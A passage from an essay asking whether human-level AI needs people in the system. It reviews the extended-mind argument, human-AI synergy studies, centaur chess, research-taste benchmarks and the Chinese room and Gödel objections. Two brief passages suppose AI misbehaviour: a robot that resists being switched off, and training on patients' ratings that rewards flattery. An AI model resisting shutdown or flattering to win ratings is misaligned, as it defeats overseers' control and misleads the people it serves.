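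Signorelli thinks conscious machines would have human weaknesses as well as human strengths. Emotions would interfere with their calculations, so they couldn't be extraordinary at both reasoning and feeling. They would also do what they wanted, and people couldn't control them. This is speculative because it depends on his own theory of consciousness, but it suggests a reason to prefer coupling even if step 4 is false. A robot that fears for its existence might resist being switched off. Avoiding that is a good reason to keep people in the system, but it has no bearing on whether general intelligence is possible without them.

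Besides, coupling a machine to a person may not give it what it lacks. If it lacks a living body, connecting it to a nurse doesn't give it one. According to Markose and colleagues' summary of another paper, remotely controlled robots don't engage in social cognition because this requires some autonomy. A robot at a patient's bedside that speaks the words of a nurse in another room may comfort him very well, but it relies on the nurse's skill to do so.

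### Who has the competence?

Suppose a nurse and a program run a ward together. The program calculates the doses and the nurse comforts the patients. If only the nurse has the social skill, working with her brings the program no closer to human level. If the program learns the skill from her, it may no longer need her. So anyone who thinks general intelligence requires human-machine integration probably has to say that the competence belongs to the pair.

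The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers famously argued for this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. In their view, a process that people would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

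This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for a pair to have a competence. If a nurse and a program together are generally intelligent, then so are Otto and his notebook, and such pairs have existed since people learned to write. They qualify mainly because the person was already generally intelligent, so a nurse paired with any machine, however simple, would also qualify.

One answer is that most objects don't meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily get information from it, and trusts that information without checking it. A toaster doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a chatbot that someone consults twice a year, but Otto's notebook still does. The trust condition is also awkward for the four-step argument, in which the person's role is to contribute judgement. A nurse who checks every dose the program suggests is contributing judgement,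 but she doesn't trust the program as Otto trusts his notebook. If she stops checking, the program fits the conditions better, but she contributes less judgement.

The mutual constraint that Gutoreva and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, but it doesn't show that the resulting intelligence belongs to the pair.

Clark and Chalmers don't really claim that general intelligence needs people in the system. On their account, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and his notebook is part of what makes it true that he believes this. Likewise, a nurse with a very good program would be a more capable nurse. This fits the idea that technology extends human intelligence, but it gives no reason to call the machine an AGI. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject even the idea that technology extends the mind, because being connected to a thinker doesn't make something part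 of the thinking. For example, a mathematician's pencil does no mathematics, even though it is closely involved in the calculation.

Definitions of hybrid intelligence don't exclude the notebook either. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* refers to goals "unreachable by either humans or machines", and getting to the museum is such a goal because neither Otto nor the notebook can do it alone.

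It works better to set a standard and ask who meets it. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Calculating doses | Comforting patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 70 | 90 |
| Program | 99 | 40 |
| Nurse and program | 99 | 90 |

If the standard is 85 on both tasks, only the pair meets it. If the standard is 65, the nurse meets it alone. So coupling with a machine is necessary only if the standard is higher than the person could reach alone. A pair like this might outperform every individual nurse, which would be valuable, but the argument would no longer be about matching a person. The table also assumes that each task goes to whichever partner is better at it, which real pairs may not manage.

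### Four ways to need people

"AI needs people" can mean at least four things.

| Sense | What it means | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | Nothing counts as generally intelligent unless people take part | A marriage needs two people |
| As parts | The finished system can't perform well enough without a person in it | A tandem needs a rider |
| During development | People have to teach the system, but can then leave | A child needs parents |
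| Only for now | Today's machines fall short, but later ones may not | Early lifts needed an operator |

The four-step argument claims that general intelligence needs people as parts of the system. If true, this would be a substantial discovery about what machines can't do. It is much easier to establish that general intelligence needs people by definition, but that wouldn't show how well a machine could perform alone. Fenoglio's view is closest to this definitional claim, and even he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the standing they now lack.

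Collins mostly supports the claim about development. Current language models clearly needed people in this sense, since they learned from what people wrote. But a nurse also needed parents and teachers to learn what she knows, and she now works without them. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger come closer to supporting the claim about the present. They say there is no evidence that machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking, and that until machines can, talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is mostly hype.

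People often shift from one of these claims to another, but removing the person from the system and measuring the results can distinguish them. If patients do worse without the person, the system needs her as a part, at least for now. If a later version does just as well without her, the need was temporary. Someone who still insists that the later version can't be generally intelligent because it doesn't include a person is using the definitional sense.

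## What people add to machines: the evidence

Researchers can only find out what a person adds to a machine if they also test the machine alone, and most don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 451 experiments in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Only 54 could show whether the pair did better than the AI alone.

### Two comparisons

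People often say that a person and an AI work better together without saying better than what. In an earlier analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for a pair that beats the person alone. They use "synergy" for a pair that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. If $P_H$, $P_A$ and $P_{HA}$ are the scores of the person, the AI and the pair, then:

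$$\text{augmentation} = P_{HA} - P_H \qquad\qquad \text{synergy} = P_{HA} - \max(P_H,\, P_A)$$

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that shows how much the two can differ. In both tasks, participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and saw predictions from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person | AI | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
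| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Both groups did better with AI than without it, but the hotel group would have done better still by accepting every AI prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, and some arithmetic supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 88 per cent of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 per cent of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The bird group got most of the way to that ceiling, while the hotel group fell 19 points short because they often chose the wrong answer when they and the AI disagreed.

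Only synergy bears on whether machines need people. Augmentation shows that people benefit from machines, which hardly anyone disputes.

### From classifiers to chatbots

The 2024 analysis covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The 2026 analysis has 1,955 comparisons of the pair with the person alone, but only 171 with the better of the person and the machine. The table gives the average results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

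| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older systems that classify or predict | Generative AI |
| Pair against the person | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores are normally distributed, a *g* of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen pair would beat a randomly chosen person about 67 per cent of the time, and a *g* of −0.35 means that the pair would beat its stronger member about 40 per cent of the time.

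Comparing a pair with the better of two measured scores is slightly biased against the pair, because which score is higher depends partly on luck. But if each score came from 50 trials and the two rivals were equally good, the bias would be only about 0.08, which is too small to explain either result.

In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did slightly better than either member alone (*g* = 0.19). This gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that creative work combines inspiration, which people were better at, with a lot of routine filling-in, which suits machines.

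Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered even more. When the person was stronger, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This suggests that pairs may not stay ahead as machines improve, since each task on which AI overtakes people would tend to move into the group where pairs do worse. The analysis compares different tasks rather than following one task over time, so it doesn't prove that this will happen.

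*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate the best language models and so may be weak evidence about working with current ones. That was a good reason to doubt the 2024 result, but the 2026 analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Many of the systems in the 2026 analysis are still probably a generation or more behind, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear.

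Both analyses leave open the possibility that people and AI could work together better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the older analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three of its experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In the newer analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

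### Doctors who ignored good advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model on more realistic work. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Then 101 American generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary resources and no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

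Doctors with access to AI did better than doctors without it, but still scored below the leading models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with GPT-5.4 on the cases where they used it, and often left valuable suggestions out of their plans. If they had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI.

Some of the doctors did propose appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, and missing an action is the models' main weakness. Across the systems tested, 3 to 25 per cent of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80 per cent of these errors were omissions. But the calculation about combined plans uses the specialists' ratings to pick out the good suggestions. A real doctor has to pick them out without those ratings, the same task the hotel group found hard.

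Other recent results are mixed. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers. This is synergy, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people alone got 55.5 per cent of the questions right, so neither was close to perfect.

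*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting how business ventures would turn out. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no improvement, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. However, the researchers combined the forecasts only after they had been made. Letting an expert argue with the model might have changed the forecasts of either.

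Poor teamwork between people and machines may be partly due to the machines. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models on how well they worked with a partner, using only tasks that each model could already do alone. Even the strongest models were far from perfect. The partners were other language models, so the result may not apply to work with people, but it suggests that a human-machine pair can fail even when the person is not at fault.

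### Chess teams

Chess is the best place to track what people add to machines over time. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer. A team of a human and a computer is often called a centaur, after the mythical half-man, half-horse.

The centaurs had their best-known success in a 2005 online tournament that allowed any kind of help. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of the chess machine Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, both went out early. One machine playing without human help got further, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it.

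ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, roughly the level of ordinary club players. They used three computers and four chess programs, and in the final they beat a team led by a grandmaster. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. He denied it and added that it wouldn't have mattered, since "Only the moves they played count."

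Cramton and Stephen could hardly have known much about chess that the grandmasters didn't, so their advantage must have come mostly from how they used the programs. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human on such a team mainly decided which program to believe when the programs disagreed.

The advantage didn't last. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final of a later tournament. In a large tournament in 2017, a program came first and the best centaur came third.

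It is hard to say exactly when centaurs fell behind, or how far ahead they ever were. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a strong 2013 program to grade moves from centaur tournaments and from computer tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often players chose the program's top choice, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. A centaur's win over a particular machine is also weak evidence about machines in general, because centaurs often had several programs to choose from.

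Software can even choose between chess programs without human help. According to Marginal Revolution, Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten versions of a chess system, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach failed, the combined system switched to another, and it played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

People may have kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents by finding moves whose value lay too far ahead for the programs of the time to calculate. Now strong tournaments sometimes end with every game drawn. An earlier champion won the title with 12 more wins than losses, but Edwards needed only two. One of these wins came from a clerical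 error, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* says the other came from an opponent's withdrawal.

Edwards still sees a role for people in long-term planning. In one drawn game of that final, he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to force a single pawn forward, a plan he thinks no program would have found.

These draws don't prove that people add nothing, since both sides are centaurs and both may be playing almost perfectly. Another commenter proposes a better test, in which 100 correspondence players with their usual equipment would play against the top programs running alone, with a limit on computing time. The commenter guesses that the people would have a slight edge.

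### Choosing experiments

Research is less clearly defined than chess, and people have often said that they contribute taste to it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They set the problems themselves and tested the other two abilities on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing a model's training data.

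The person or model being tested acts as the researcher and only describes experiments. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single powerful chip and reports the results, so programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. At least two human experts attempted each task without AI help, and the best attempt became the standard.

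The main score is a compute multiplier:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

$C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach a score of $s$, the final score of the expert or the model, whichever is lower. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost 282 dollars on average, compared with 9,123 dollars for an expert.

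The experts were still better at one thing, telling which improvements were real. The strongest of them first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to make this distinction. A person could bring the habit of repeating experiments to a joint project, but the model could also get it from a line in its instructions.

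The AI systems and the experts differed little in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

Real research also lacks a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so their results might have fallen just as much.

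*TasteVal* doesn't test how well models choose a problem, which Matthew Schwartz found Claude needed experts' help to do. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among people was 77 per cent. Random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4 per cent of the time. However, the test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better.

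Neither test included a person and a model working together, so they can't measure synergy. But *TasteVal* does show that an unaided expert is no longer the safe choice for designing this kind of experiment.

A human-AI team produced the 2026 analysis of human-AI teams and left a clear record of who did what. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question, set the criteria for including papers, registered their plan in advance and designed the system. AI agents then found 15,495 records by following citations, selected 2,403 papers for closer review, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company made similar checks.

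The criteria probably mattered a great deal, because different ones would have produced a different answer. But nobody ran the analysis with an agent choosing the criteria, so the record shows what people contributed but not how much worse the result would have been without them. The same is true of Levent Alpöge's steering of the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Comforting and teaching

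Chess moves and test scores provide little evidence about the skills that people most often claim are distinctively human. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' experiment could get credit for recommending counselling, but they never had to counsel a patient. Vaccaro and colleagues drew on several reviews of AI in education, but these are mostly about students who learn with ChatGPT. Testing whether a teacher and an AI together teach better than either alone would require a different experiment.

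The empathy studies described earlier compared replies by people with replies by AI, or changed the label on a reply. None had a counsellor and an AI write a reply together. The AI's lead was much smaller over carefully selected human replies than over undergraduates' replies. If the pattern from other tasks holds, an undergraduate who edited the AI's reply would probably make it worse, while a trained crisis responder might improve it. This is only a guess about single written replies, and it doesn't extend to other kinds of support, such as keeping a promise to come back at four in the morning.

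Labels also complicate the comparison. Readers rated medical advice labelled "human + AI" as no more empathic than advice labelled "AI", so a person working with an AI could write a better reply and still get a lower rating because of the label. A good experiment would randomly assign clients to a counsellor, an AI or both, tell only some of them which they had, and check how they were doing several months later.

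Chung (2021) argues in *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* that people who select and interpret AI art bring emotions, culture and personal history that are hard to put into a program. The same argument would apply to general intelligence. It is plausible, but the paper has no experiment showing that people's selections are better than a machine's. Chung also wants to feed these selections back into the models so that the models can learn from them. If that worked, the curator would be more like a teacher than a permanent part of the system.

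### Useful now, necessary for ever?

Experiments like these are very useful to a hospital deciding what to do this year. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital should give doctors access to a good model and find a way to make them consider every suggestion it makes. The results don't show that the hospital should do without doctors, since the models still made dangerous omissions and someone has to examine the patient.

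These results are much weaker evidence about what machines can ever do. When a pair beats an AI, the person has added something that this particular AI lacked. Cramton and Stephen added something that the programs of 2005 lacked, but the conclusion that good chess requires people would have been wrong within a few years. Human contributions may last longer in areas without chess's fixed rules and clear winner, but the experiments don't show how long.

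A result in which the pair does worse than one of its members alone is also inconclusive. The person may have had valuable knowledge and used it badly, as the doctors did. And the 2024 analysis required separate scores for the person, the AI and the pair, so it left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. Anyone who thinks that general intelligence belongs only to people and machines together would expect those tasks to provide the best evidence.

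No number of successful human-machine pairs could prove that a future machine will need a human partner. But if a machine working alone matched the best nurses at comforting frightened patients, over months and with patients unlike those in its training data, that one result would show that this skill doesn't require a person in the system.

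## General intelligence by computation alone

Nobody has yet tested a machine nurse that thoroughly, so whether computation alone could be enough is still partly a question of theory.

### Having a mind and behaving as if one had

Many people who think computation could be enough for general intelligence accept functionalism, the view that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. Pain might be the state that injury usually causes, that makes someone believe something is wrong with their body and want the state to stop, and that leads to wincing unless a stronger desire prevents it. In people, the activity of certain nerve fibres might play this role. On this view, a robot whose silicon chips played the same role would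 also be in pain.

The claim that a computer could match human behaviour is weaker. An actor can wince without being in pain, and a patient can hide severe pain from a nurse. Functionalism can explain both cases because it considers internal states. The actor has no state with the right causes and effects, while the patient has one but also badly wants to seem brave. Maudlin brought up the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a look-up table. The table would match human conversation without anything like a human mind's internal organisation, so a functionalist can agree that it doesn't think.

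People can also accept one claim and doubt the other. The philosopher John Searle rejects functionalism but is willing to suppose that a program could converse perfectly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation but argue that engineers can't reproduce it in practice by training machines on data.

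Defining human-level AI by performance requires only the claim about behaviour. Functionalism matters more for questions such as whether a machine nurse could feel sorry for a patient.

### Training a model

The usual computational route starts with a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers estimates the probability of each possible next token. Training reduces the average error:

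$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ represents the network's adjustable numbers, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, $x_t$, after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose a nurse's note continues "allergic to penicillin". If the network gave "penicillin" a probability of 0.2, its error on that token is 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the error falls to 0.9. Learning more than grammar can help a network predict some text. For example, being able to do arithmetic helps it predict the total dose at the end of a note.

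Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the scores are based on the judgments of people, who compare pairs of answers so that a second model can learn to predict which answer they would prefer. For other tasks, a program can check the result, as Lean does with proofs.

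A reliable checker lets the model become better than the people it learned from, because the score no longer depends on what a person would have written. This may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. But no program can check whether a patient feels less frightened. If the score is the patient's rating straight after a conversation, training may reward flattery.

### Copying a brain

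Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain instead of training a new system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with three steps:

1. Scan the brain's structure in enough detail.
2. Translate the scan into a working model, including how the parts affect one another.
3. Run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer.

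To emulate a brain on a computer, engineers would need to know which details to copy, but they wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read. If copying the connections between neurons and the strength of their signals is enough, the task is much smaller than if engineers must also copy the chemistry inside every cell.

According to the same review, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect it soon, and thought it might arrive only after AGI or never. They mentioned limits in scanning and computing power, and one pointed out that parts of the ten-year Human Brain Project had missed their ambitious goals. AI could speed up the work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation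 Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Emulation probably won't produce the first AGI, but it is a useful test of the argument for integration. An emulation of an experienced nurse would start with her memories of her family, training and colleagues, so Collins's objection that machines lack an upbringing would be much weaker. Damasio could still object if the simulation left out her body.

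A functionalist would probably consider the emulated nurse a person, so in one sense this system would include a person. But she would be a program, not a living person joined to a machine, and she wouldn't need an interface to supply a missing ability.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

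One common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a better reply. If people asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be about him. The philosopher David Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is a distinct mind that the running program creates, with its own beliefs and memories. This doesn't prove that such a mind exists, but it means Searle can't rule one out by noticing that he doesn't understand Chinese, even if he has memorised the whole program.

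Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Searle could respond that a language model is still a program, which a person could in principle work through by hand. But if a model needs a trillion calculations to produce one word, a person doing one a second would take more than 30,000 years. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process would understand.

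Searle applies the same argument to emulation. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse (the junction between two neurons) in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce understanding. A functionalist would reply that the pattern is enough for understanding, so the example mostly restates the disagreement.

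Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't support integration. He assumes that the answers are perfect, so the missing understanding makes no difference to performance. He also thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that people might build an artificial machine with the same powers as a brain. But he denies that running a program could ever be enough for thought.

Searle's Chinese room already has a person in it. He also considers a robot with a man inside who handles its symbols without knowing what they mean. Searle says the robot and the man together still understand nothing of what people tell the robot. If the man could read Chinese, he would be the one who understood, so putting a person in the system doesn't give the program the understanding Searle thinks it lacks.

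### Gödel's theorem

Another well-known objection, unlike Searle's, is about what computers can do rather than whether they understand. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system, $F$, that includes basic arithmetic has limits. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel constructed a sentence, $G_F$, which in effect means "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true.

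The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1961 to argue that minds aren't machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. Suppose that some program, $F$, captured everything a mathematician could ever prove. She could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the Gödel sentence $G_F$ is true, but $F$ couldn't prove it. So $F$ doesn't capture her ability, and the same goes for any other program.

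The trouble is that she can be sure of $G_F$ only if she knows that $F$ is consistent. Gödel's reasoning by itself gives her just this:

$$\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$$

The mathematician can prove that if $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, but $F$ can prove that too. She has an advantage only if she can also tell that $F$ is consistent, and a program that captured all her reasoning would probably be far too complicated for her to check. She also makes mistakes, so her own reasoning may not be consistent. Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

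The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Lucas and Penrose, because a program that proves hundreds of new theorems may still have a Gödel sentence it can't prove. But any such limit hasn't stopped machines from solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

If Penrose's argument were sound, it would come closer than Searle's to supporting integration, because a mathematician could contribute a skill that no computer has. But she would have that skill without the computer. Penrose thinks it comes from physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. Engineers who understood those processes might be able to build a device that used them, so the argument would rule out ordinary computers but not every artificial machine.

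### Can mathematics describe a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. The University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, gives their two premises: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. Smith says in the university's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming this problem would take a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus.

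Brains may be too complex to model exactly, but an emulation might not need to be exact. Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but a computer can simulate weather that looks realistic. Similarly, an emulated nurse might soon start making different choices from the original and still be a good nurse.

Landgrebe and Smith's premises are a weaker objection to training, because a trained model doesn't have to be a model of a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without simulating how he thought. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a conversation is also a complex system, since what people say depends on their history and on everything said so far. That is a reason to doubt that a five-minute chat can show whether a machine could support someone well for years. But many nurses support their patients very well without being able to model them mathematically.

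If Landgrebe and Smith's argument is sound, it rules out human-level AI on a computer. Adding a person to the system would supply what the computer lacks, because a person has the kind of brain they describe, but that person would already be at human level alone. The argument also leaves open whether people could build another kind of artificial complex system, perhaps from living cells. It gives no reason to think that a human-machine interface is the only solution.

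### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program could behave as people do, but claim to prove that finding it from examples of human behaviour is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that they soon become astronomical. For a problem of size $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

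Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data consist of situations, $s$, paired with what people did in them. She wants a program, $A$, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies this condition:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

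$\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution the situations come from, and $n$ measures how complex they can be. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, a program that picked at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$, and her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

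The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable. The task is to decide, from examples of yes-or-no questions and their answers, whether a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program clearly beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed. Her method would therefore give her a fast solution to an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it can't exist.

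*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof needs it to work on almost any data that a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more structured than such data needs to be. A chess player, for example, nearly always makes a legal move. A method could exploit this structure and still fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance.

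Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Its mathematics would apply equally to recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which computers learned to do years ago. It would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

Similar worst-case results are common. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof that deciding whether a neural network with just two hidden units can fit a set of examples is among the hardest problems of its kind. Engineers still routinely train much larger networks, because the data they use needn't be the worst case.

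Van Rooij and colleagues expect machines to look human-like in casual tests but fail more rigorous ones. Some evidence fits this, such as the models' mistakes about a flower in plain view, but the same mistakes would be unsurprising if learning human behaviour were merely difficult. Children also learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Evolution has probably given them brains suited to the task, but this only shows that a good starting point can make the problem manageable.

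Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he doesn't claim it does. Someone might still repair the proof by describing the structure of human behaviour precisely and showing that such behaviour is hard to learn.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to matching human behaviour, which is different from doing tasks as well as people. A model that learns from a proof checker is trained to find correct proofs, whether or not a person would have written them. The repaired proof also wouldn't apply to emulation, which starts from a scan of a brain instead of examples of what people do.

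Of the four objections, this one would give the best practical reason for integration. If learning from data can't reproduce human thinking, the easiest way to get such thinking into a system may be to include a person. Van Rooij and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They want researchers to use computational ideas to understand the mind, not to build one. Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that one way of building such machines is impractical. Emulation or some other route might still work, so it doesn't follow that people are necessary.

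### People who helped and then left

Trained models depend heavily on people, even when the models run without human involvement. People wrote the text they were trained on, rated their answers and chose their goals. Such models fall between a machine that does not depend on people at all and a system that includes a person.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) describes AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear, to varying degrees, to do people's cognitive work. One example is the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person who woke people for work. People had to design and make the clock, and someone still has to set it each night. But nobody has to stay up to make it ring, so it would be odd to call the clockmaker part of the clock.

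The same reasoning applies to the people who write a model's training text and rate its answers. If they all stopped work tonight, the finished model would answer questions just as well tomorrow. Its knowledge would gradually become outdated as new drugs came out, but so would the knowledge of a nurse who never read anything new. The writers and raters may still deserve credit or payment, because people can have a claim on the value of something without being part of it.

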